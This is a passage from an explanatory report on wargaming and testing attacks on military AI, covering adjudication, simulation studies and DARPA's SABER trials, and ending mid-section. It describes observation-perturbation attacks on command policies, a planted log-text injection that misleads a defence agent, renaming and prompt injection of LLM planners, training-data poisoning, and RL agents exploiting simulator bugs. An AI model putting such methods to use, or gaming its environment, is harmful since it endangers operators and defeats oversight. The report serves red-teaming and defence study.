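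Adjudication methods differ in how far they rely on the umpire's judgment rather than written rules. CSIAC's *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* classes them as free, semi-rigid or rigid. It treats the influence of chance separately, so an umpire using free adjudication can still roll dice.

**Expert judgement** is the most flexible method. The umpires hear what red proposes and what blue has prepared, then give a ruling. They can deal with an attack that nobody foresaw, which matters when the game is meant to find such attacks. Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), who run games at the US Naval War College, defend the practice in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*. They argue that a person's reasoning is open to challenge and can change, whereas people often accept the same ruling from a computer model without question, which is automation bias among the umpires themselves.

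Expert umpires need to know something about the subject they are judging. Downes-Martin (2013) argued in *Adjudication* that the usual methods become unreliable on novel problems for which there is little experience or data. He thought one main cause was that organisers treat umpires as impartial controllers when they are the dominant players. He also objected to making the players' decisions the main output of a game. Compton and colleagues come close to the opposite view, holding that a game's value lies in the players' conversations and hardly at all in what happens among the umpires. They may be right about a battle between familiar ships. But in a game about attacks on AI, the umpires' beliefs about whether patches work will shape the war, and therefore what the players discuss. The report on such a game should record the umpires' reasons as carefully as the players' moves. Rank can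 also distort a ruling. Slides from Professional Wargaming list "Senior Officer Present" as an adjudication method, alongside personal judgement and a panel.

**Fixed rules and tables** treat every team alike. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used a very simple rule in a tabletop exercise on 21 July 2026. Members of two US House committees played the United States in a crisis over Taiwan, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played China. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, each side spread tokens over ten "attack surfaces", including ports, railways, sensor manipulation and prompt injection. A side won a surface if it had three more tokens there than its opponent. In the third move, the Chinese side targeted undefended logistics software, including its training data and the inputs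 to its models.

This kind of rule is good for studying what politicians choose to protect. It can't show how hard it is to poison a logistics model, because a token counts as much toward a successful attack on training data as on a port. The CSIS game can support the conclusion that its American players left AI-enabled logistics exposed, but not that an attack there would have worked.

Umpires can use dice to decide whether an attack succeeds. If they estimate a 30% chance of success, somebody rolls a number from 1 to 100, and the attack succeeds on 30 or less. The umpires don't have to pretend to be certain, and players cannot plan around a known result. But rolling dice does not make the umpires' estimate more accurate. Each attack also gets only one roll in a game, so an unlikely result can send the game in a direction it would seldom take. Organisers with time can play out both success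 and failure.

**Precomputed test data** give umpires better-founded odds to roll against. Compton and colleagues describe forums at the Naval War College where military and scientific experts agree on the odds of common engagements before a game and put them in look-up tables. They suggest that simulations run in advance could help fill the tables. Organisers could make a similar table for the SEI game's patch by printing the pattern, filming someone wearing it at several distances, and running the film through blue's detector. If the detector missed the wearer on 70% of passes at 50 metres and 20% at 15 metres, the umpire would roll against 70 while the drone stayed far away and against 20 once it came close, which would give blue a reason to fly lower. The table should count whole passes rather than single video frames, because one good frame may be enough to raise an alert. A result from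 a car park may not hold in the rain at a real perimeter, but it is a better basis for a ruling than a vote.

Attacks on machine learning can be easier to judge than most cyberattacks. The Professional Wargaming slides class cyber, politics and morale as "unmeasurable" engagements, in which human nature or lack of data matters more than calculation. By comparison, organisers can measure the effect of a printed pattern quite well if they have the detector it targets. Poisoning and backdoors are harder to judge, because their success depends on access to blue's data over months.

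For attacks that begin with a break-in, umpires can borrow a check from models of cyber conflict. CNA's *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* (2024) compared a model of network intrusions with real data and found that the lengths of intrusions followed the same distribution in both. In the model, intruders only stay long enough to achieve anything if they are several orders of magnitude better at avoiding detection than defenders are at detecting them. This is plausible because even a small daily risk of discovery compounds. An intruder who runs a 5% risk each day has a chance of 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%, of lasting the 60 days that a slow poisoning attack might need. At a daily risk of 0.1%, the chance is 94%. An umpire who lets red stay in the network for two months is therefore assuming a very low risk of discovery, and should state that assumption.

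### Multiplying guesses

Where test data are missing, umpires often break an attack into steps, guess the probability of each and multiply the guesses together. They might do this for a red soldier who approaches the fence wearing a patch.

| Step | Guess |
|---|---|
| The pattern, designed on a substitute model, transfers to blue's detector | 0.5 |
| It still works when printed, at the angles and in the light of that day | 0.6 |
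| No other drone detects the soldier | 0.4 |
| The operator, watching the video, does not notice either | 0.7 |

All four must happen, so the chance of success is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.084,

or about one in twelve. Breaking the problem up has real merits. The umpires have to state what the attack depends on, players can dispute one number without disputing everything, and blue can see which step would be cheapest to block.

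The 8.4% estimate is less precise than it looks. If the umpires had put the third step at 0.8 instead of 0.4, the result would double to 0.168, about one in six, however carefully they had estimated the other three. More than one of their guesses is probably off. If each could be wrong by 0.2 in either direction, the lowest combination gives 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.012 and the highest gives 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.302. The attack then succeeds somewhere between one time in 83 and one time in three, a 25-fold range that an umpire hides by announcing only "8.4%".

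People easily forget that each number in the multiplication must be the probability of that step *given that the earlier steps have succeeded*. The third guess of 0.4 might be reasonable if the other drones used a different kind of sensor. But if the whole swarm runs the same detector, a pattern that has just fooled one drone will probably fool the next. Raising the third step to 0.9 gives 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.189, more than twice the original answer. Dependence can also work against red. A pattern strong enough to defeat a detector may be garish, which makes the soldier wearing it easier for a human to spot. If that lowers the last step from 0.7 to 0.3, the original chain falls to 0.036. With both corrections the result is 0.081, close to the umpires' original answer, but only because the two errors nearly cancel. They would no longer cancel after a small change to the scenario, such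 as a night attack with the operator asleep.

Dependence matters even more when an attack is repeated. Suppose red sends 20 soldiers in turn, all wearing the same pattern, and needs only one to get through. If each had an independent 0.084 chance of success, at least one would get through 83% of the time. But whether the pattern transfers to blue's detector will be the same for all 20. There is a 50% chance that it does not transfer, in which case nobody gets through. If it does, each soldier's chance is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.168, and at least one of the 20 gets through 97% of the time. Overall, red gets someone through in about 49% of games. A white cell should therefore roll once per game for anything the attempts have in common, and once per attempt for the rest.

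### Secrecy and uneven expertise

Umpires would have to guess less if the people who know the numbers shared them. Designers of cyber war games have had this problem for longer than designers of AI games. In the Atlantic Council's *Pathologies of Obfuscation* (2021), Nina Kollars and Benjamin Schechter of the US Naval War College attribute the problem to two features of the field.

The first problem is constant change. The college ran a war game on critical infrastructure in 2017 and again in 2019. Between the two games, the financial sector moved quickly to cloud computing, and the software, protocols and organisations in the other sectors changed too. Kollars and Schechter compare this to a naval game in which the ocean might freeze for three hours and then dry up. The problem is worse in AI games, because a table of patch results is valid for one version of a detector, and blue may retrain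 the detector before the next game.

The other feature is scattered knowledge. Security firms hold detailed data about attacks on their clients and have commercial reasons not to share them. Defence Department data are held in separate, highly classified programmes. As a result, there is no agreed list of cyber weapons and their effects. Such lists exist for missiles, with their ranges and hit probabilities. Players therefore have good reason to distrust any cyber database a designer makes up. For a military vision model, a contractor might know the detector's weak spots, a test unit how it performed outdoors, and an intelligence service what the enemy can do. Few people will have clearance for all of this information, and the umpires may not be among them.

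Secrecy makes uneven expertise worse. Kollars and Schechter report that specialists tend to know their own field in detail and use its jargon, while few understand the whole. Government officials, company engineers and experienced war gamers may misunderstand one another. A white cell can be full of experts whom nobody consults, or it can lack the one it needs and have to invent data on the spot. In a game like SEI's, a machine-learning engineer may judge correctly that a patch would fool the detector but not know whether a sentry would see a man in a patterned coat. The sentry's commander may be able to judge what the sentry would see but not whether the patch would work.

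The remedies they propose are modest.

- **Narrow the scenario.** Games about national strategy can keep to a small set of agencies and companies that everyone recognises. For games at a lower level, where this is harder, designers should state what they have simplified and which assumptions they have made.
- **Let umpires and players talk.** Instead of chasing a realistic number for every piece of malware, umpires can discuss effects openly with the players as the game goes on. They should always be honest about how they reached a ruling.
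- **Simplify the weapons.** Designers increasingly offer menus of attacks and defences, or cards that a player can hold and use. A good card is simple enough for a general to grasp and convincing enough to keep an engineer from arguing about it.

Cards would suit attacks on AI well. One might read: "Patch. Hides one person from one type of detector. Needs six weeks and a similar model to practise on. Roll to see whether it works on the target model." The card shows all players the attacker profile and the umpires' assumptions, and a classified version can use better numbers under the same rules. One risk is that players will choose only from the cards. Red in the SEI game had no menu, worked from the functions of the system, and surprised blue 11 times. A sensible compromise is to let red write its own attacks on blank cards and have the umpires set their requirements and odds.

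None of this produces the missing data. Kollars and Schechter thought a unified database of cyber effects was unlikely to appear soon, and mainly hoped that people would be honest about not having one.

### The US Army's AI Table Top Exercise 2.0

A game can also do without adjudication, as the US Army's AI Table Top Exercise 2.0 (AI TTX 2.0) did. The exercise was not about attacks on AI, although it is easily mistaken for one that was.

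The Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, designed the half-day exercise, which took place at the Pentagon. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) dates it to 27 April 2026. The "2.0" in its name distinguishes it from a first exercise in September 2025, which led to projects on AI tools for front-line units, budgeting and supply chains.

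The scenario was a crisis in the Indo-Pacific in 2027. An adversary used AI to launch waves of cyberattacks on the Army's networks, adapting to the defences faster than human defenders could respond. Executives from 14 companies attended. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) named 12, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and CrowdStrike, and the other two asked to stay anonymous. The Army asked them how AI agents could improve its cyber defence and how to overcome the weaknesses of a patchwork of old and new networks.

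Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes the event as a seminar, with no contest between teams. Each executive suggested how to handle the crisis, and officers and officials then asked questions. Nobody simulated the attacks step by step, so there were no successes or failures to count.

The exercise produced ideas and plans. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, head of Army Cyber Command, wrote down 19 points, none of them a product. The most important, in his view, was that the Army has to decide how much risk to accept from AI agents acting on their own, perhaps more in war than in peace. The Army also planned to pilot promising tools within 30 to 90 days. One follow-up is Project Griffin, a pilot for agents that monitor the Army's network sensors and respond to intruders. Harper (2026), in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity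 initiative*, reported in October that the Army had picked Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology from more than 100 submissions, for work worth $2.6 million in total. Many of the participants in the April exercise sell this sort of product. They agreed that the Army needs automated defences, and they may well be right, but the exercise did not test any.

The exercise also did not test an attack on the Army's AI. In the scenario, the enemy used AI to attack an ordinary network, which falls outside adversarial machine learning. Nobody poisoned a model, planted a backdoor or fed false data to one of the Army's agents. Participants discussed, but did not try, luring and manipulating the adversary's AI agents, which would be an attack on machine learning by the Army. According to Axios, Eubank told reporters that the Army had barely begun to work out how to protect its own AI.

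The gap matters more now that the Army is buying such agents. In August, Wayne Sok, a product manager for the Army's defensive cyber tools, warned companies that vulnerable agents could leave the network worse off than before: "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed" (Lawrence, 2026, *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*). The Army's requirements include adjustable confidence thresholds for automatic action, an audit trail, an "undo" function, and a master switch that stops the more drastic actions within seconds.

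Designers can use STPA-Sec to turn Sok's worry into a game. The loss is that units in the field can no longer order ammunition. The hazard is a network that blocks its own legitimate traffic, and the unsafe control action is an agent that cuts off a healthy logistics server. Red, with access to one unimportant computer, writes text into a log that the agent will read, making the server look like the source of an attack. Engineers can measure beforehand how often this works, since the software will exist and testing it takes little effort. The tabletop game is the right place to study whether the officers on duty notice that the agent is wrong, how long they take to press "undo", and whether they dare to leave the agent running afterwards.

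## Computer simulations: attacking the AI that controls forces

The umpires of a tabletop game have to guess whether an attack would fool the enemy's AI, but a computer simulation can run that AI, give it false information and record its orders.

### The simulation loop

In most of these experiments, a learned policy commands one side. A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns information about the battle into an order. Developers train it by reinforcement learning. The policy commands its side in many simulated battles, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make orders that led to high scores more likely.

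1. The simulator holds the true state of the battle, such as the position and health of every unit.
2. It gives the policy an observation, which usually covers only part of the state, such as a map of the units that scouts have found.
3. The policy issues an order, such as "tanks attack the northern crossing".
4. The simulator works out the movement, fighting and losses, and updates the state.
5. It adds or subtracts points, and the loop starts again.

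An attacker can alter the observation before it reaches the policy, for example by changing an enemy unit's position on the map. Where several policies each control one unit and exchange messages, the attacker can alter those messages. The attacker can also make the opposing force behave in ways that lead the policy into mistakes, without altering any data. This last method needs no access to anyone's computers during the battle, so any enemy army could try it.

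For an attack on observations, the attacker's problem is:

minimise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] by choosing δ₁, δ₂, …, δ_T, with ‖δ_t‖ ≤ ε at every step

- **r_t** is the number of points the defender scores at step t, and **T** is the number of steps in the battle.
- **E** is the expected value, meaning the average over many battles. Chance affects the fighting and often the policy's choice of order.
- **δ_t** is the change to the observation at step t. If the true observation is o_t, the policy receives o_t + δ_t.
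- **ε** is the largest change allowed, and **‖δ_t‖** is the size of the change. The limit stands for what the attacker can do without somebody noticing.

The attacker can change what the defender observes but not the true state of the battle. A false observation lowers the defender's score only if it changes an order and the new order makes the battle go worse. But errors build up over a battle, as *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. A tank column sent the wrong way at step 10 is still in the wrong place at step 20, even if every later observation is accurate.

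### How one false position changes an order

Suppose Blue defends a river with two crossings, one at kilometre 0 in the north and one at kilometre 10 in the south. Its policy averages the reported positions of three Red platoons and sends Blue's only reserve to the crossing closer to that average. The attacker can shift one reported position by up to 2 km.

| | Platoon A | Platoon B | Platoon C | Average | Reserve goes |
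|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positions | 2 km | 3 km | 9 km | 4.7 km | North |
| Altered report | 2 km | 5 km | 9 km | 5.3 km | South |

Two platoons then attack in the north, where Blue has no reserve. If Blue scores one point for holding the river, and holds it 80% of the time with the reserve in the right place and 30% of the time without it, the false report lowers Blue's expected score from 0.8 to 0.3.

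An accidental error of the same size would usually do no harm. The order changes only if platoon B's reported position moves more than 1 km south. An error spread evenly between 2 km north and 2 km south would do that a quarter of the time, while the attacker does it every time.

If the platoons were at 1, 2 and 9 km, the average would be 4 km, and the attacker would have to move one report by more than 3 km, which is over the limit. If the reserve could drive from one crossing to the other in a few minutes, the attack would change the order but not the result.

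### Two early studies

Chen (2022), in *Rethinking Adversarial Examples in Wargames*, simulated an air raid in Command: Modern Operations, a commercial war game. Blue sent an RQ-180 reconnaissance drone to find an airfield and F-35 fighters to bomb it. Red defended with anti-aircraft weapons and F-22s. Chen ran the raid once with a plain airfield and once with patterns and lights on the airfield meant to confuse Blue's recognition software. A fuller version of the paper is titled *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field*.

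| | Plain airfield | Disguised airfield |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect the target | 1 second | 358 seconds |
| Time to locate it | 1 second | 705 seconds |
| Ammunition used | 6 | 16 |
| Aircraft lost | 0 | 4 |
| Length of the mission | About 6 minutes | About 31 minutes |
| Result | Target destroyed | Blue gave up |

The drone identified the disguised airfield only from about 3 nautical miles away, where Red's air defences shot it down.

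Chen's simulation represented the disguise as a detection coefficient instead of attacking a model. The coefficient was 1 for the plain airfield and a random number between 0.1 and 0.9 for the disguised one. Because the simulation assumes that the disguise works, its results cannot support Chen's conclusion that such attacks would have a "subversive impact" on operations. They do show how a detection failure could spread through a mission, from a late identification to a lost drone to a warned enemy. A more useful version would run the raid several hundred times at each value of the coefficient to find the value at which Blue starts to lose. Testers could then measure whether any real pattern lowers detection that far.

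In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2024) from Purdue University and the US Army Research Laboratory attacked a reinforcement learning policy that commanded a Blue force against a Red force following a fixed script. The researchers used a version of the strategy game StarCraft II with military symbols, realistic terrain, and speeds and weapon ranges scaled to real equipment. In the TigerClaw scenario, written by Army experts, Blue's armour attacks across a dry riverbed with only two usable crossings. In the other scenario, based on the National Training Center in California, Blue defends Fort Irwin.

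At each step the policy received a map image of 256 by 256 pixels and a list of 287 numbers representing details such as unit types and health. It then chose whether each group of units would do nothing or attack towards one of nine sectors. Blue gained 10 points for each Red unit destroyed and lost 10 for each Blue unit destroyed. In TigerClaw, Blue also gained 10 for each of its units that crossed the riverbed and lost 10 for each that retreated.

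The attacker knew the policy's weights and could change the map and the numbers before the policy received them. Dabholkar and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every input slightly in the most damaging direction. The method needs a correct answer to push the model away from, and a battle has none, so they used the order that the policy rated highest.

They trained policies with two common algorithms, A3C and PPO, and ran 100 battles at each attack strength. In most cases the median score dropped steeply at an ε of only 0.05 or 0.08. They judged 0.1 the best compromise between damage and secrecy. At that level, the PPO policy in TigerClaw sent its forces to sectors with no enemy in them. Blue's aviation, which Blue needed to win, ended the battle with 2% of its health on average, while Red's aviation kept 77%. At Fort Irwin, the attacked policy retreated instead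 of pursuing Red. Blue's losses rose only slightly, but far more of Red's force survived, so an umpire who counted only Blue's casualties would have missed most of the effect.

The attack had little effect on the A3C policy in TigerClaw, but that policy scored much worse than PPO even without an attack. To test whether the algorithm made the difference, Dabholkar and colleagues stopped a PPO run early, when its scores were about as low as A3C's, and found that the partly trained policy resisted the attack in much the same way. Both policies tended to give the same order whatever small changes the attacker made to their inputs. A policy that hardly reacts to its inputs is hard to mislead, but it may not react to a real enemy movement either. Comparisons of robustness should therefore give the score under attack as well as the percentage lost, because a policy that already scores badly may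 lose little when attacked.

Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to a real headquarters. Most of the damage came from faint changes spread across the map image, but an enemy who had taken over a few sensors would be more likely to add, remove or move whole units. The study also reports no battles with random noise of the same strength, so it is unclear how much of the loss an ordinary bad data link would have caused. Dabholkar and colleagues proposed defences, including filters to detect altered inputs, training under attack, and policies with mathematical guarantees, but did not test them.

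### Attacks on teams of units

Later studies gave each unit its own policy, which is closer to a drone swarm than to a headquarters. Such teams have an extra weakness because their units need to agree. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of focus fire, in which all units shoot the weakest enemy first to eliminate it quickly. If altered observations make a different enemy look weakest to each unit, the team spreads its fire and loses its advantage, even though each unit is still following a sensible rule.

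Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, attacked one unit at a time. At each step, a learned attacker chose the unit whose mistake would do the most harm and the order to trick it into carrying out, using false observations. The attacker did not have the target policies' weights, so it computed these observations on substitute policies that imitated the targets. They tested the attack in StarCraft II battles, on both ordinary teams and teams trained to resist attacks.

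| Size of the team | Ordinary team's wins, before → under attack | Resistant team's wins, before → under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 8 units | 100% → 0% | 94% → 0% |
| 24 units | 100% → 22% | 90% → 24% |
| 27 units | 94% → 28% | 84% → 29% |

In the largest battle, training the team to resist attacks lowered its result by ten percentage points when nobody attacked the AI and raised it by one point when somebody did. The teams may have resisted other attacks better, but against this one the gain was too small to justify the loss.

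The results apply to an attacker who alters an observation at every step. Chen and colleagues call the setting strictly black-box, but their attacker could practise on the target team beforehand and take over its units' actions while doing so. A red team would probably need a captured swarm to do this.

Attacking a single unit was much harder to detect than a rival method that disturbed every unit, though the rival method did slightly more damage in the two larger battles. On a scale where 1 means perfect detection, a detector of abnormal behaviour scored 0.91 against the rival method in the 27-unit battle and 0.36 against the attack on one unit.

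*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that disrupts one unit and then the units that would come to its aid. In one illustrated battle, it struck the first unit at step 5 and the helpers between steps 6 and 8, and the whole team died. A team trained against the same attack adapted and won.

Attackers can also target the messages between units. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026), a study with authors from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, examines an attacker who alters some of the messages one unit receives. It distinguishes an attack's *success* (the unit acts differently) from its *impact* (the effect on the whole team). An attack that makes a drone fly around the left side of a hill instead of the right has succeeded, but the drone may still arrive.

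Standen and colleagues pushed the unit towards the action it rated worst, or weighted each alternative by how bad the unit rated it. They also used gradients to choose the messages, the victim and the moment. Choosing messages this way did at least as well as choosing at random in almost all tests. But the full set of techniques improved the attack in only half of the 30 scenarios, even though the attacker had full knowledge of the target. Umpires should not assume that an expert red team will always time its attack much better than a lucky red team.

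### Attacks on language-model planners

An attacker can target a planner built on a language model through the words it reads. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) changed only the names in planning problems. Each problem defines a set of objects, the actions available, what must be true before each action and what changes after it. A conventional planning program ignores what the names mean, but a language model tends to rely on their ordinary meanings. If a file calls every bridge a "wall" and defines a wall as something vehicles can cross, the conventional program still finds the route.

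The attacker again seeks to minimise the probability that the target's plan reaches the goal, but does so by changing names instead of shifting positions. Obadinma and Zhu trained a small language model to choose the names. It generated several sets at a time, a target model tried to plan with each set, and the small model received a reward when the plan failed. The resulting names lowered planning performance by over 70%, even for planning methods designed to be robust, and they worked on models with different architectures.

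A staff officer would notice a file full of absurd names, and Obadinma and Zhu did not try to avoid detection. Still, armed forces routinely use code names and abbreviations, and an AI planner might fail on some of them even without an attack. Checking every plan with a conventional program would catch the invalid ones. The headquarters would then have no plan, but that is usually better than acting on a wrong one.

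Attackers can also plant content in a document that the planner reviews. *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning* (2026) tested planners that draft a plan, receive feedback and revise it. The attack targets the first draft, because later rounds often fail to correct a bad start. When the attacker could see records of the planning, the attack succeeded 76.1% of the time across six planner designs and five language models. The tasks were civilian ones, such as screening job applicants. An intelligence planner that reads captured papers or public posts is exposed to the same attack, though its enemy would seldom see the planning records. *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation* (2025) raises the further concern that allied forces may connect their models, which would let one injected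 instruction affect them all.

Some failures happen without a clever attacker. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on 136 scenarios taken from wars since 1945. They removed between 20% and 80% of the tactical information, or added conflicting reports from sources that looked credible. Performance fell severely as they removed more information. An exercise that plants false reports should therefore include a comparison run with the same amount of ordinary confusion. Otherwise the organisers may credit the red team with damage that ordinary confusion would have caused anyway.

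### KataGo: a weak player beats a champion

The clearest demonstration that an opponent's behaviour can be an attack comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversarial policy, an opponent whose only purpose was to beat the Go AI KataGo. The policy played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. It could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but it could not read the weights. During games, it could act only by placing stones.

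The first version led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, meaning without looking ahead before each move. Because this trick depended on a detail of the scoring, Wang and colleagues blocked it with a hand-written rule and trained again.

The second version lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman level of search, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Yet the attacker played Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. Strong human players learned the technique and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

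*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developers had already begun, was to train the program on positions that showed the trick. For the second, Tseng and colleagues had attacker and defender take turns to retrain over nine rounds. For the third, they built a Go program on a different kind of network, a vision transformer. They then trained new attackers against each program. The table gives the number of positions examined per move because more search makes the programs stronger.

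| Defence | Result against the original attacker | Result against a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the trick | Never lost | Lost 56% of games at 65,536 positions |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Resisted it | Lost 81% at 512 positions, but only 4% at 4,096 |
| Different network | Lost 2.5% at 512 positions | Lost 78% at 65,536 positions |

The attacker from the ninth round of the contest also beat the final defender in 42% of games at 65,536 positions. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. A person who has seen one version can easily deal with the others, but the programs did not generalise in that way.

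The defences did make attacks take more effort, and defending against any one known attack took little effort. The defences may be enough if an enemy will have only one chance and cannot practise on the defended system. They give much weaker protection to a drone that the enemy can capture and study for months.

KataGo is also an example of how a high average score can hide a weakness. Suppose a policy wins 98% of battles against each of 99 kinds of opponent and 3% against the hundredth. Its average is 97%, but an enemy who discovers the hundredth kind will always use it and win 97% of the time. Adding more ordinary opponents to the test raises the average without fixing the weakness. Organisers need to train an opponent specifically against the policy they are testing. *AdvPlan-Bench* (2026) does a simple version of this for planning software by sampling many possible replies to a plan and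 choosing the most damaging, and reports that this makes a tougher opponent.

### Repeated runs and fair comparisons

Simulated battles use little more than electricity, so researchers can run them in large numbers. Dabholkar and colleagues ran 90 copies of the game at once and trained their PPO policy on about 134,000 battles. Large numbers matter because luck affects every battle. If a policy wins half its battles, the 95% margin of error on its win rate is about ten percentage points after 100 battles and about one point after 10,000.

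Simulation also lets organisers change one thing at a time. They can start two battles with the same weather, positions and sequence of random numbers, and attack the policy in only one. To test a defence, they need four conditions: neither attack nor defence, the attack alone, the defence alone, and both together. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) used all four on a simulated humanoid robot that had to reach a goal. AI agents revised the attacks and defences in response to each other.

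| Runs that reached the goal | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| **No defence** | 8 of 8 | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| **Defence** | 8 of 8 | 25 of 120 (21%) |

Overall, the defence did not help. Of the 120 runs with both attack and defence, 90 used attacks that had stopped the undefended robot, and the defence let the robot reach the goal in 11 of them. The other 30 used attacks that had done no harm on their own, but only 14 of those runs reached the goal. The defence was also harmless on its own, so the combination probably caused the other 16 failures. One likely reason is that the attacking agents had designed some of their later methods to exploit the defences. Without the runs that had an attack but no defence (the top right-hand cell), all 25 successes would have appeared to be due to the defence.

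### When the attack exploits the simulator

Reinforcement learning finds whatever raises the score, including mistakes in the simulator. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) describes an early experiment in which a policy found a fault that let armoured vehicles cross impassable terrain. In another case, which Jakob Foerster contributed to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), StarCraft II units learned to run out of the area the training software controlled. The game's built-in AI then took control of them and fought quite well.

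A learned attacker can exploit simulator bugs in the same way. If a simulator reports a drone's position as zero whenever the drone crosses the edge of the map, the attacker might herd Blue's drones over the edge. The organisers would then record a devastating attack on Blue's navigation that no real enemy could carry out. Several checks can expose such results.

- **Watch the battles.** Foerster's team found the problem when they looked at what the units were doing. Organisers should replay the attacker's most successful battles with an officer who knows the terrain and the equipment.
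- **Test for impossible events.** A short program can flag any vehicle that crosses a cliff, exceeds its top speed or leaves the map. It can also flag altered observations that no arrangement of real units could produce.
- **Change irrelevant details.** The length of a time step or the position of the map's edge should make little difference. If the attack stops working when they change, it probably depends on the software.
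- **Repair the fault and train the attacker again.** If it still wins, the first result may have contained a real weakness as well. Wang and colleagues did this with KataGo's early passes and found a more serious problem behind them.

A fault in the simulator can also leave a lasting weakness in the policy. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's entry in a contest between AI fighter pilots. Within 800 feet of its opponent, the entry tended to break off and seek a better position for the next exchange, while the opponent kept attacking head-on. It lost the final. Pope and colleagues suspected that the habit came from training, in which they had made the aircraft ten times as hard to destroy. Correcting that setting after training does not remove the habit, because it is in the policy's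 weights. When an attack depends on a simulator fault, organisers should therefore run the same policy, without retraining it, in a corrected simulator. If the attack still works there, the policy needs fixing as well as the simulator.

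## Field trials: attacking real autonomous vehicles

Field trials test whether an attack works against a complete vehicle in real conditions, with glare on its cameras and mud under its wheels. A faulty simulator can let an armoured vehicle cross terrain where a real one would get stuck. Field trials are expensive and often secret, so little evidence from them is public. The best-known result comes from eight US Marines, two of whom hid under a cardboard box. DARPA's SABER programme has the most detailed public plan but no public results. Australia, Britain and the United States attacked robotic vehicles in a joint trial in 2023 and released almost none of their measurements.

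### What SABER combines

SABER tests AI that interprets sensor data, such as object detectors, but not language models or other generative AI. In the programme's formal invitation to bid, Bastian treated earlier laboratory results as an upper bound on what attacks can do. In that work, researchers usually had access to the model's weights and complete control over its inputs. Whether attacks come close to that bound on a battlefield was an open question.

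The red team can use four kinds of method, which DARPA abbreviates as PACE:

- **Physical** methods change what the sensors see. One suggestion in the solicitation is to print adversarial patches on glare-resistant material, so that sunlight does not wash out the pattern.
- **Adversarial AI** means computing inputs that mislead a model.
- **Cyber** methods break into computers, for example to copy a model's weights or alter its training data.
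- **Electronic warfare** uses emissions to disturb sensors or the data they send.

DARPA's launch statement for the programme, *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), quotes Bastian as saying that nobody had fully explored how an adversary could combine such methods. DARPA calls such a combination an "AI kill chain". For example, red might break into a vehicle's computer, copy the model's weights, use the copy to compute a pattern, then print the pattern and put it beside a track the vehicle will use. If the break-in fails, red has to compute the pattern on a substitute model.

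Because DARPA counts only effects on the AI, the red team is allowed to alter sensor data so that the vehicle's software steers it the wrong way, but not to take over the steering directly. A real enemy would not be bound by this rule.

### Who attacks, who defends and who keeps score

Research companies develop the attack tools, and one company is to combine them into a single kit. A government team from national laboratories and other public research centres uses the kit to attack vehicles supplied by the blue teams, which are existing government-funded research groups.

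The government team also designs and evaluates the exercises, and the programme's score mainly measures that team's performance. The team could make many small decisions in its own favour, such as whether to discard a run after a flat tyre, though nothing suggests bad faith. A separate white cell would make the results more convincing.

Blue supplies the vehicles, but under the solicitation red gets no passwords, pre-installed backdoors or model weights before it attacks. DARPA added in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that it would experiment with several levels of access, from white-box down to "hidden-box", which appears to mean that red cannot even query the model. If the organisers repeat one attack at each level, they will learn how much secrecy protects a real vehicle. Zhang and colleagues could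 measure this effect only on a small image classifier.

The exercises also include a working system for retraining the models, which makes poisoning possible. Bastian's solicitation gives the example of tampered training data that makes a vehicle drive badly in one kind of environment but well on test ranges. When a bidder asked whether blue was certain to train on data that red had poisoned, DARPA gave no guarantee but said it would test poisoned data pipelines. Red therefore has to get its data past whatever checks blue makes, as an enemy would.

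The red team will tell the blue team what weaknesses it found, but SABER does not pay anyone to fix them. The trials can therefore expose weaknesses without measuring how long a repair takes or whether it withstands a new attack.

### Slowing a ground vehicle

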